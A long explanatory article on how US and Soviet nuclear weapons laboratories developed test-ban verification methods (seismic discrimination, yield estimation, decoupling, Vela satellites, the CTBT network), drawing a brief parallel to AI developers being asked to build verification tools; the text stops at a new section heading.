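# How nuclear weapons laboratories built arms control verification technology, and what it suggests for AI developers

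## What were the weapons laboratories, and what did arms control ask them to verify?

Nuclear arms control agreements limit the testing, number or spread of nuclear weapons. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping such an agreement. It depends on equipment such as seismometers that detect distant explosions, satellite sensors, radiation detectors, and seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. Much of this equipment came from the weapons laboratories, which design nuclear weapons. The US laboratories are Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. The Soviet ones were Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, which now do the same work for Russia under other names.

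### Fissile material, warheads, yield and tests

Fissile material is material that can sustain a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atomic nucleus, releasing more neutrons that split further nuclei. Weapons use two kinds, highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Enrichment plants make highly enriched uranium by raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 from under 1 percent in natural uranium to, typically, about 90 percent. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor, and a chemical plant then separates it out. Producing either material takes large industrial sites, which inspectors can watch. This is one reason agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons concentrate on fissile material.

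A warhead is the complete explosive device that a missile, bomb or shell carries. The nuclear explosive package at its center holds the fissile material and the chemical explosive that compresses it. The rest is ordinary but very rugged engineering: the arming and firing system, a radar, a generator that supplies neutrons at the right moment, and locks against unauthorized use.

Yield is the energy an explosion releases, measured in kilotons of TNT equivalent. One kiloton is 4.184 × 10¹² joules. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of roughly 15 kilotons. Chelyabinsk-70 finished its first warhead for a submarine-launched missile in 1960. *New Perspectives on Russia's Ten Secret Cities* (Bukharin, Cochran and Norris, 1999) gives the warhead's yield as one megaton, or 1,000 kilotons.

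A nuclear test is the firing of a nuclear device under instruments to see how it performs. *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), a study by the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body to the US government, counts 1,032 US tests between 1945 and 1992, 815 of them underground. Most tests involved the nuclear explosive package without the rest of the warhead. The study considers "experiments" a better word for many of them, since designers were trying out new concepts and some did not work as expected. Failures helped designers correct the computer models they used to estimate how a weapon would behave in conditions that no underground test could reproduce. Until 1992 a test was the definitive check on a designer's work, so any limit on testing restricted the laboratories' most important tool.

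### The American laboratories

Los Alamos, in New Mexico, began in 1943 as part of the wartime Manhattan Project, and its staff built the first nuclear devices within about two years. Sandia began in 1945 as an ordnance engineering division of Los Alamos, on a military base near Albuquerque. It became a separate corporation in 1949, with the telephone company AT&T as its first manager. The government set up Livermore, in California, in 1952 as a competitor to Los Alamos, partly because the physicist Edward Teller and others felt that Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb. Livermore's charter was to pursue different designs from Los Alamos, and the first few it tested, in 1953 and 1954, failed.

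Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosive package. Sandia designs the non-nuclear parts and fits the complete weapon to the missile or aircraft. Those parts include radars, locks and electronics that must work unattended after years in storage. Monitoring devices have similar requirements, which probably helps explain why Sandia engineers appear so often in the history of verification. Los Alamos and Livermore entered more than 50 formal design competitions against each other during the Cold War, and their rivalry occasionally worked as a check. According to the National Academies, Livermore researchers developed and began to test an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb, and Los Alamos showed that the concept was infeasible.

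The federal government owns all three laboratories, pays for them, and hires contractors to run them. The University of California ran Los Alamos and Livermore for decades. The money now comes mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-autonomous agency within the Department of Energy. The agency requested $30.0 billion for fiscal 2026 to fund the laboratories and everything else it oversees, according to the Congressional Research Service.

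The three laboratories do both weapons work and verification work. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2024) lists weapons design and support for the international system that watches for nuclear tests among their activities. A later National Academies appendix, *MDV at the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (MDV stands for monitoring, detection and verification), describes how the laboratories currently divide the verification work, based on information they provided. Livermore specializes in modeling the signals of underground explosions. Los Alamos contributes space-based sensors and has trained international inspectors for 50 years. Sandia supplies optical sensors for satellites and develops tags and seals for treaty inspections.

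### The Soviet laboratories

The Soviet government founded Arzamas-16 in April 1946 on the lands of a former monastery at Sarov, about 400 kilometers from Moscow. Bukharin and colleagues call it "the Los Alamos of the Soviet Union". The authorities removed Sarov from all maps in 1947 and had sealed it off completely by 1948. "Arzamas-16" was a postal code name, taken from a town 75 kilometers away. The laboratory employed 25,000 people at its peak in the 1980s.

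In 1954 the Soviet government decided to build a second design center, in the Urals. It wanted to relieve Arzamas-16, speed up work on thermonuclear weapons, have two teams that could review each other's work, and make the weapons complex more likely to survive a war. The new center, Chelyabinsk-70, started in 1955 with about a third of Arzamas-16's design staff. The two laboratories designed some warheads in parallel, but Chelyabinsk-70 took the main role in designing warheads for submarine missiles, gravity bombs and artillery shells. A separate institute in Moscow designed non-nuclear components, much as Sandia did in the United States.

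From 1953, the Soviet weapons laboratories were owned and funded by the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, a deliberately bland name for the department that ran the whole nuclear program. The ministry managed the designers directly, with no private contractor or university in between. By the late 1980s it had about 150 institutes and facilities and more than a million employees.

Both countries also had seismologists and radiation physicists outside the weapons complex, in universities and, on the Soviet side, in the institutes of the Academy of Sciences. Unlike the staff of a closed city, these scientists could usually publish their work and meet foreign colleagues. But they had no warheads to measure with a detector, and no test site where they could explode a device of known yield and record the result. The weapons laboratories had both, but they worked under heavy secrecy. As late as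 1999, a foreigner typically needed at least 45 days to get a visa for one of the closed cities.

### What each agreement needed checked

The main agreements differ in what they restrict, and so in the evidence that would expose a violation.

| Agreement | What it restricts | What someone has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Whether an explosion took place in any of these environments |
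| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 (in force 1970) | Bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them | Whether anyone has diverted nuclear material from peaceful use |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 (in force 1990) | Limits US and Soviet underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons | How large each explosion was |
| INF Treaty, 1987 (in force 1988, collapsed 2019) | Eliminates US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Whether the missiles are gone and the factories make no more |
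| START I, 1991 (in force 1994) | Limits each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers, carrying 6,000 warheads | How many missiles and bombers each side has, and how many warheads count against them |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 (not in force) | Bans all nuclear explosions | Whether an explosion of any size took place anywhere |
| New START, 2010 (expired February 2026) | Limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads | Much the same as START I, with simpler inspections |

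A dispute over verification limited the scope of the 1963 treaty. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the United States and the Soviet Union first discussed a ban on all tests but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. They settled for banning the tests that each could detect without entering the other's territory. Underground testing continued for another three decades.

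National technical means are the satellites, air sampling equipment, seismometers and other instruments that a state operates by itself to watch from outside, mostly as part of its intelligence work. The parties to most of the later treaties promised not to obstruct them, for example by deliberately hiding objects. The two 1972 agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, one on missile launchers and one on missile defenses, relied on these means alone. The negotiators chose to count launchers, missiles and bombers, since warheads in storage could play no part in a surprise attack. That choice helped make the agreements verifiable from outside, because a satellite can photograph a missile silo but not the contents of a bunker.

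Cooperative measures take place on the territory of the party being inspected (the host), which consents to the other party (the inspector) carrying out checks there. The Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on such measures from the start, in the form of safeguards, which are the measurements, seals, cameras and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons. States accepted safeguards comparatively early because most of the sites were civilian. The superpowers accepted cooperative measures between themselves later, with the INF Treaty. Inspectors visited missile bases and watched the destruction of missiles, and a permanent team monitored what left the factory gate. START I went further, with a 74-page inspection protocol and regular exchanges of data that inspectors could compare with what they found on a visit.

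Inspectors under these treaties still did not have to confirm that a particular object was a nuclear warhead. Counting rules assigned warheads to missiles and bombers, and inspectors spot-checked individual missiles against the declared numbers. An agreement to dismantle warheads, or to limit those in storage, would require a more direct test of the object, and the host country would not want that test to reveal the warhead's design.

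The two test bans that came after 1963 raised different verification problems. Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, everyone knew that explosions were taking place, often at known sites, and the dispute was over their size. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, so verification depends on the smallest explosion that a network can distinguish from an earthquake or a mining blast. The treaty's network of seismic, underwater-sound, low-frequency-sound and radioactivity stations is mostly running, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, according to *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026), a release from the CTBTO, which runs the stations. The United States, Russia and China are not among the 179. According to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon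 states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026), Washington and Moscow both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, and President Trump has accused Russia and China of testing already, which they deny.

Limits on arsenals have fared worse. New START expired on February 5, 2026. Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's limits in place and Washington declined, according to the Russian daily Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). The Trump administration wants a new agreement that includes China. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have 5,000 or more, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The three presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19 and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to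 Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that their statement contained no steps toward limits on weapons.

Verified agreements have been rare for some time. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) sorts 128 arms control agreements of all kinds, from 1817 to 2021, by the oversight they provide. Nearly 40 percent had none. There were 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The count comes from a two-day research event and depends on the categories used, but that choice is unlikely to explain a drop from 17 to zero. The laboratories developed much of their verification equipment before that drop or for treaties that never came about.

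### Designers as verifiers

*Verification of Nuclear Arms Reductions* (Pregenzer and Dreicer, 2009) lists what Sandia, Livermore and their sister institutions had contributed since the 1960s. The list includes satellite sensors to detect atmospheric explosions, help with the design of the global seismic network, a joint US-Soviet experiment at both countries' test sites in 1988, and the factory-gate monitoring system for the INF Treaty. Pregenzer and Dreicer were laboratory scientists making a case for their own employers, which they called "essential" to future verification. But the equipment was real, and most of it drew on knowledge from building and exploding weapons.

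The people best able to build the verification technology worked for laboratories that the agreements would limit. A physicist who had measured dozens of American nuclear explosions at close range knew better than almost anyone what a Soviet one would look like from a distance, but the physicist's laboratory depended on continued testing. When the United States stopped testing in 1992, it also stopped developing new weapons. Laboratory leaders had reason to expect this, and some argued against test bans in Washington while their colleagues built the sensors that a ban would need.

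The same question now arises about AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. In July 2026, members of their staff asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development (Fortune, 2026). In September, a group of New York legislators wrote a letter calling on the companies to set up an independently verifiable pacing framework themselves, arguing that they have the technical expertise (New York State Assembly, 2026).

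## How can a nuclear test be detected from far away?

A nuclear explosion produces signals that travel far beyond the blast. In the atmosphere, it produces a bright flash, a pressure wave, a radio pulse and radioactive debris that winds carry across borders. Under the ocean, even a small explosion makes a sound that instruments can detect 10,000 kilometers away. Rock traps most of the light and debris from an underground test, so distant observers have to rely mainly on ground shaking. Many thousands of earthquakes also shake the ground each year, which is why underground tests have been the hardest kind to verify.

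Two kinds of ground wave matter most. P waves are pulses of compression that pass through the Earth's interior. They arrive before surface waves, which travel along the outside. Seismologists express the size of either as a magnitude, which is the logarithm of the ground motion after a correction for distance. A difference of one magnitude unit means a tenfold difference in motion.

### The network designed in Geneva

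President Eisenhower refused to open political talks on a test ban until scientists had agreed on how to monitor one. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev called this a delaying tactic but accepted the condition in May 1958, according to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. Experts from four Western and four Eastern bloc countries then met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21. The US delegation included Ernest Lawrence, a co-founder of Livermore who opposed a ban, and Robert Bacher, a physicist who moderately favored one.

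The Conference of Experts settled on four methods: recording pressure waves in air and water, collecting radioactive debris, recording seismic waves, and detecting the radio pulse. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, by the CIA official Scoville, describes how the seismic method determined the size of the network. The experts wanted at least five stations to clearly record the first movement of the ground from any suspicious event. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground at every station should first move away from the source. An earthquake happens when two blocks of rock slip past each other, which pushes the ground in some directions and pulls it in others. If some stations record a pull first, the event was an earthquake. But the first movement is often faint, and vibrations from wind, waves and traffic can hide it, so the stations have to be close together.

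The Western delegation calculated that monitoring for one-kiloton explosions would require about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviet delegation proposed 100. The Western side then suggested designing for five kilotons, which reduced its estimate to between 160 and 170 land stations, and the Soviet side accepted that number shortly before the conference ended. Sixty of the stations would be on islands, and about ten ships would cover the open ocean. Stations would be 1,000 kilometers apart in earthquake zones and farther apart elsewhere. Each would have about 30 specialists.

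The experts expected this network to identify at least 90 percent of seismic events equivalent to five kilotons or more. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, they estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on the continents would still look just like a deep five-kiloton explosion. For each one, an inspection team would have to search 40 to 80 square miles for fresh tunnels or signs of recent work, and perhaps drill hundreds of feet down for a radioactive sample.

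The Geneva plan was still a large advance on what existed. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* reported that the American intelligence network of the period could detect underground explosions of 10 kilotons or more with near certainty, but could not identify them as nuclear. The plan's weakness was that the experts had seismic records from only one underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test, which Livermore had fired in Nevada in September 1957.

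### New data from Nevada

Diplomats began negotiating a treaty on October 31, 1958. That month the American laboratories had completed Hardtack II, a series of 37 weapons and safety tests. Seven were underground, and five of those produced seismic waves strong enough to be used to check the experts' assumptions. In January 1959 the US negotiators presented the results and said that small underground explosions would be considerably harder to detect and identify than the experts had believed.

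The Soviet government refused for months to consider the new data, then sent its scientists to a second technical conference in November 1959. Much of the argument there concerned the relation between an explosion's yield and its magnitude. With M for magnitude and Y for yield in kilotons, the American scientists fitted their data with

M = 3.65 + log Y

The Soviet scientists left out the smaller explosions, recalculated some of the magnitudes, and arrived at

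M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For a one-kiloton explosion, the American line gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet line 4.2. The two lines cross at about 45 kilotons, so the disagreement was greatest for the small explosions a violator would be most likely to try. Small earthquakes greatly outnumber large ones, so the difference in magnitude led to very different estimates of how many earthquakes a year exceed the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion. The 1958 conference had estimated 10,000. The American scientists now put the number at 25,000 and the Soviet scientists at 3,000.

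Both sides had technical reasons for their choices. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko wanted to exclude two stations in southern California because they had given much lower readings than others for the same explosion. He also distrusted every reading taken between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometers from the source. The American statistician John Tukey replied that throwing out such readings distorted the result. The delegations argued just as hard over whether the standard American seismograph was good enough to produce valid data.

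Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the American delegation included both supporters and opponents of a ban. The transcripts contain no evidence that the Soviet scientists did not believe their own arguments. Five explosions at one test site were too few to settle the question. That would take more explosions of known yield, which only the weapons laboratories could supply.

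### The Berkner panel and Project Vela

While the diplomats argued, the White House looked for ways to improve the Geneva network without adding staffed stations. It convened a Panel on Seismic Improvement, led by the geophysicist Lloyd Berkner, on January 6 and 7, 1959. The panel's twelve members included university seismologists and physicists, as well as Sandia president Julius Molnar and Kenneth Street of Livermore.

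The panel criticized the Geneva plan for relying mainly on one clue, the direction of the first P wave. It recommended also measuring surface waves, which its members thought would identify at least a quarter of the earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more. They proposed replacing the ten seismometers at each station with about 100, so that analysts could reduce noise by combining the records. They also suggested placing unmanned stations 170 kilometers apart in earthquake zones, about 35 for each staffed station. The equipment for each unmanned station would cost $10,000 to $30,000. Another option was to lower seismometers into holes thousands of feet deep, away from surface noise.

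The panel also concluded that governments had neglected seismology compared with other sciences, and it called for vigorous research. Later in 1959, the government took up the proposal as Project Vela and assigned it to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), a Pentagon office that pays outside organizations to do research. Of the project's three branches, Vela Uniform dealt with underground explosions, Vela Sierra with ground instruments that could detect explosions at high altitude, and Vela Hotel with satellites. *Vela Uniform, the Nation's Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a paper from the early years of the program, connects the work to the US policy of signing a treaty only if an effective control system could police it.

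No US institution had the expertise to run all of Vela Uniform, so ARPA divided it into about forty major contracts. Universities and companies studied how waves travel through the Earth, built better instruments and developed ways to analyze the records. Barth estimates that government funding for seismology grew more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s. ARPA also paid for the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network, which put identical instruments at about 120 stations in some 60 countries so that seismologists could compare records directly. *Seismograph diplomacy* reports that the US government presented the network to host countries as basic science and did not disclose its full surveillance purpose.

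The weapons laboratories did work that universities could not. They set off explosions whose yield, depth and exact time they knew, studied source physics (how the rock around an explosion melts, cracks and passes on energy), and built the sensors for the satellites. Outside seismologists needed the test explosions to correct their theories. In the early 1960s, many expected explosions to produce almost none of the sideways shearing waves that earthquakes make, but some Nevada tests produced strong ones because the blast released stress already stored in the rock. After that, seismologists trusted a method of identifying explosions only once it had worked on records of real ones.

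### Telling explosions from earthquakes

By the 1980s seismologists were applying a series of checks to seismic events, and each check ruled out some earthquakes as possible nuclear tests. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, describes the methods in detail. Its advisory panel included staff from all three American weapons laboratories.

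The simplest way to distinguish an earthquake from a nuclear test is by location. Seismologists work out where an event took place by comparing the arrival times of its P waves at several stations. If it happened under the sea and underwater microphones recorded no explosion, it was an earthquake. This rules out a large share of events, since many earthquakes occur under the oceans. Two-thirds of the Soviet Union's earthquakes happened off its Pacific coast.

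Depth rules out many more seismic events as possible explosions. The deepest underground nuclear explosions had been about 2.5 kilometers down, and drillers had made almost no holes deeper than 10 kilometers. Many earthquakes start far below that. To find the depth, an analyst looks for a second pulse, which traveled up from the source and bounced off the surface before going down into the Earth. The longer the delay between the first P wave and this pulse, the deeper the source. Depth estimates can be several kilometers off, so the study treats an event as certainly an earthquake only if it lies below 15 kilometers. Location and depth together ruled out more than 90 percent of Soviet seismic events.

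For the shallow events on land that remain, the most reliable method compares two magnitudes. The body-wave magnitude, m_b, measures P waves with a cycle of about one second. The surface-wave magnitude, M_s, measures surface waves with a cycle of about 20 seconds. An explosion pushes outward suddenly from a small region, which produces strong P waves with short cycles. An earthquake breaks rock along a fault that may run for kilometers, which produces more of the long-cycle surface waves. An earthquake therefore usually has a larger M_s than an explosion with the same m_b. On a chart of one magnitude against the other, explosions and earthquakes form two separate groups.

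The method becomes harder to use as events get smaller. Below about m_b 4.5, surface waves are often too weak for stations outside the country to record, especially those from explosions. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that stations inside the Soviet Union could lower the limit to about m_b 3.0. There are many more events to examine at that level. According to the office's study, about 7,500 earthquakes a year worldwide exceed magnitude 4.0 and about 59,000 exceed 3.0.

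Mines and quarries cause a different problem, because a chemical explosion pushes outward just as a nuclear one does. Large quarry blasts usually consist of many small charges fired a fraction of a second apart, which can leave a recognizable pattern in the record that a single large charge does not. Fewer than one industrial explosion a year exceeded one kiloton, but American mines regularly fired blasts of about 0.2 kilotons.

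A violator might also try to hide a test in an earthquake's signal by firing it just after the earthquake. In the 1980s, a Soviet explosion of about half a kiloton went off roughly a minute after waves from a large earthquake in the eastern Soviet Union had begun arriving in Norway. The explosion was invisible on the ordinary record, but it stood out clearly when analysts filtered out the low-frequency waves, because small explosions produce more high-frequency motion than distant earthquakes do. In July 1985, a group of seismometers in Norway detected a quarter-kiloton Soviet test from 3,800 kilometers away, with a signal about 30 times stronger than the noise.

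### From magnitude to yield

To check the 150-kiloton limit of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the United States had to estimate the size of each Soviet explosion. The usual formula has the same form as the two rival equations of 1959:

m = a + b log Y

Here m is the body-wave magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. The constant b describes how quickly magnitude rises with yield, and a depends largely on how well the rock under the test site transmits P waves. Seismologists find both constants by plotting magnitude against yield for explosions of known yield. For most of the treaty's early years, they relied on American explosions in Nevada and a few French ones.

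The US government classified the constants it used, but *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gives a formula for large Nevada explosions. In the form above, its constants are a = 3.96 and b = 0.8. Both happen to fall between the American and Soviet values of 1959.

Nevada is geologically active, and the hot, possibly partly molten rock deep beneath it absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits P waves efficiently. An explosion there therefore looks bigger to a distant seismometer than the same explosion in Nevada. To correct for this, seismologists raise *a*, the constant in the formula relating magnitude to yield, by an amount known as the bias. Evernden and Marsh argued for a bias of 0.45. After denying for years that any correction was necessary, the US government adopted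 a bias of 0.2 in 1977.

Suppose a Soviet test has a magnitude of 6.1. Rearranging the formula gives log Y = (6.1 − a) / 0.8. With the Nevada constant, log Y is 2.675 and the yield is about 470 kilotons, more than three times the treaty limit. Correcting for a bias of 0.45 raises a to 4.41, which lowers log Y to 2.11 and the yield to about 130 kilotons, within the limit.

| Bias for Semipalatinsk | Value of a | Yield implied by magnitude 6.1 |
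|---|---|---|
| None | 3.96 | about 470 kilotons |
| 0.20 (US government from 1977) | 4.16 | about 270 kilotons |
| 0.35 (used in the Office of Technology Assessment's study) | 4.31 | about 170 kilotons |
| 0.45 (Evernden and Marsh) | 4.41 | about 130 kilotons |

A difference of a quarter of a magnitude unit could make a compliant test look like a violation. Both countries began observing the limit in 1976, and in the years that followed, the largest tests at Semipalatinsk rose from magnitude 5.8 to 6.2. With the official bias, several appeared to be well over 150 kilotons, and in 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Evernden and Marsh blamed the charge on the government's choice of bias.

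The best evidence for a larger bias came from methods that did not depend on P-wave strength. Surface waves mostly bypass the hot rock under Nevada, so seismologists also estimated Soviet yields from surface-wave magnitude (M_s). Uncorrected P-wave yields were three to four times higher than these estimates. P waves also travel more slowly through hot rock, and their travel times separately indicated a bias of about 0.45 magnitude units.

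Even with the correction Evernden and Marsh preferred, five large Soviet tests averaged about 175 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit. They thought the excess might be real, or might come from an even larger bias or small errors in the formula. In calculations included in the Office of Technology Assessment's study, seismologists used slightly different curves and a bias of 0.35, and found that the six largest tests from 1976 to 1986 averaged about 150 kilotons.

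The study also considered the error that would remain even if the bias were corrected perfectly. Yield estimates scatter because rock varies from place to place. If the uncertainty is a factor of two, 95 percent of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion will fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A country that tests right at the 150-kiloton limit should therefore appear to exceed it about half the time. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the limit, and the same method put about as many American tests over it. Livermore was one of the first groups to examine the whole pattern statistically, and its treaty verification leader, Milo Nordyke, told the Senate in 1987 that Soviet testing was consistent with compliance. His testimony was credible because Livermore had the data to make a case for cheating if the evidence had supported one.

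Seismologists could also reduce the uncertainty by averaging the yield estimates from P waves, surface waves and a third type of wave that travels through the Earth's crust. In Nevada, this reduced the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.3. To do as well at Semipalatinsk, they needed a few Soviet explosions whose yield had been measured independently. The two governments arranged such measurements for 1988 by letting each side place instruments at the other's test site.

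### Decoupling

An explosion in solid rock crushes and cracks the material around it, which sends out a strong seismic wave. If the same device goes off in a large empty cavity, the pressure spreads over a much larger area of rock. If the cavity is large enough, its walls flex and spring back without breaking, and the seismic signal is far weaker, an effect seismologists call decoupling.

Scientists at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked mainly for the Air Force, developed the theory in 1958 at the suggestion of Edward Teller, then director of Livermore. They calculated that a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, in which case the Geneva network would miss an explosion of about 300 kilotons. The theory became a serious obstacle in the test ban talks. Soviet scientists rejected it outright in 1959, and one suggested that a large cavity might even strengthen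 the signal.

The United States first tested this with nuclear explosions under Project Vela. In October 1964, it fired a 5.3-kiloton device called Salmon about 800 meters underground in a salt deposit in Mississippi, leaving a cavity with a radius of about 17 meters. In December 1966, a second team lowered a 0.38-kiloton device called Sterling into that cavity and set it off, and seismometers that had recorded the first shot recorded the second. After allowing for the difference in yield, analysts found that the cavity had weakened the signal by a factor of about 70, which lowers the magnitude by about 1.8. RAND's factor of 300 would have lowered it by about 2.5.

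The experiment confirmed that decoupling works but also showed its practical limits. Larger explosions need larger cavities. If cavity volume rises in proportion to yield, a 10-kiloton explosion at the same depth would need a cavity about 100 meters across, and the 300-kiloton explosion of the 1959 debate would need one more than 300 meters across. A larger nuclear explosion had created the cavity used for Sterling, but a country hiding its tests could hardly use that method. It would have to dig or dissolve the cavity in secret and dispose of the material.

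High-frequency waves also help monitors detect muffled tests. The Office of Technology Assessment accepted that decoupling weakens low-frequency waves by a factor of 70, but estimated that the factor falls to between 7 and 10 at high frequencies, which nearby stations can record. It concluded that decoupling was not credible above 10 kilotons. Between about 1 and 10 kilotons, a violator would probably need a salt deposit. Most experts thought that a good network inside the Soviet Union, together with strict treaty rules, could monitor a limit of around 5 kilotons. Below 1 or 2 kilotons, a cavity in granite or even loose sediment might be enough, and the office found no convincing evidence that seismologists could reliably identify muffled explosions that small.

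### The Vela satellites and the flash of 1979

Satellites offered a much clearer view of tests in the atmosphere. The first pair of Vela satellites went up in October 1963, about a week after the Limited Test Ban Treaty came into force. Los Alamos and Sandia supplied the instruments, and DARPA's *Vela* describes the program as support for the treaty. The early satellites carried detectors for X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons, which a nuclear explosion in space would send out in all directions. From 1967, improved models also carried optical sensors called bhangmeters, pointed at the Earth.

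A bhangmeter is an optical sensor that detects the two flashes of a nuclear explosion in air. The fireball is extremely bright at first. Within a fraction of a second, the shock wave heats the surrounding air until it turns opaque and hides the hotter interior, so the light dims. As the shock wave expands and cools, the air becomes transparent again and a second, longer flash appears. Lightning does not produce this pattern, and the time between the flashes indicates the explosion's yield. The laboratories knew the pattern because they had measured it at their own atmospheric tests.

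Roger Hagengruber, a Sandia vice president, later said in the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Lab Showcases Mixing Arms Control and Development* that technology from Sandia and Los Alamos made the limited test ban possible. The dates support only part of this claim. Governments signed the treaty in August 1963, before any Vela satellite was in orbit, and they could already detect most atmospheric tests by their debris and pressure waves. The satellites closed a gap in coverage of space and remote oceans, and the prospect of them may have reassured skeptics in Washington.

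On September 22, 1979, a Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the far south of the Atlantic or Indian Ocean. Earlier double flashes in the Vela record had come from known nuclear tests, and this one looked like an explosion of a few kilotons at most. Suspicion fell on Israel and South Africa, which both denied testing. But the satellite was ten years old, and its radio-pulse sensor no longer worked. The readings from its two optical sensors, called bhangmeters, also differed more than they should have for the second flash. Aircraft searched for debris but found none.

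A White House panel under Jack Ruina, a former director of ARPA, concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion. It suggested that a tiny meteoroid had struck the satellite and thrown off fragments that reflected sunlight. Many scientists at Los Alamos and in the intelligence agencies disagreed, and pointed to underwater sounds recorded at about the same time as the signal. Later researchers also cited reports of radioactive iodine in Australian sheep. The combined evidence now favors a nuclear test, though no government has admitted to conducting one. The case shows why monitoring systems use several kinds of sensor, since a second working instrument in orbit could have settled the question within days.

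### What the international network can detect now

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty's network closely resembles the one that the Geneva experts sketched in 1958. The treaty calls for 170 seismic stations, nearly the same number as the experts proposed, plus 11 stations for underwater sound, 60 for low-frequency sound in the air and 80 for radioactive particles, some of which also measure radioactive gases. A Group of Scientific Experts from many countries did much of the preparation. According to Pregenzer and Dreicer, the group designed the basic seismic system and tested ways of exchanging and analyzing data before negotiators wrote the treaty.

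North Korea's nuclear tests have been the clearest trials of the network. The first, in 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton, yet more than 20 stations recorded it even though the network was far from complete. The sixth and latest, in 2017, reached about magnitude 6.1. *North Korea Stopped Nuclear Testing in 2017* (Starr, 2026) reports nearly 1,400 earthquakes linked to the tests since then. Because earthquakes can follow a nuclear test, inspectors could miss one if they treated aftershocks as a sign of a natural earthquake, as the Berkner panel suggested in 1959.

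The CTBTO says the network can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tons of TNT (half a kiloton) or more. Sensitivity varies by region, and nearby stations can pick up much smaller events. The network may not be able to identify an explosion of that size in a cavity.

That distinction is central to the most serious recent accusation. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and had used decoupling to hide its tests. Another State Department official later cited a magnitude 2.75 event that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded. China denied the charge. The CTBTO replied that it had found nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion. It later said the station had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, and that the data alone could not establish their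 cause.

An event of magnitude 2.75 could be a nuclear explosion of one or two kilotons in an ideal cavity, 20 or 30 tons of ordinary explosive packed into rock, or one of the tens of thousands of natural earthquakes of that size each year. The explosive yields are scaled down from an estimate by the Office of Technology Assessment, which matched magnitude 3.0 to a fully decoupled explosion of roughly 2.6 to 3.8 kilotons in rock that transmits waves well. The surface waves would be far too weak for the usual comparison of magnitudes. The public seismic evidence therefore neither proves nor rules out the American claim, and any stronger evidence remains in intelligence files. *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*, a German think-tank paper by Rombach and Wirth, also treats the charge as unconfirmed.

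The United States is still working on the problem that Sterling posed. Sandia develops ways to detect small or deliberately hidden tests and is modernizing the US center that analyzes the data, according to the National Academies. On September 30, 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026). The explosion, in a tunnel, imitated a decoupled nuclear test, according to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026).

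## How did each side measure the other's explosions in 1988?

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974 but did not ratify it until 1990. By the 1980s they disagreed openly about how to measure the yield of an underground explosion. The Soviet government thought distant seismometers were accurate enough. The Reagan administration wanted American technicians to lower a cable into the ground about ten meters from each large Soviet device. In 1988 the two countries tried both methods on the same two explosions, one in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk.

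### An unratified treaty

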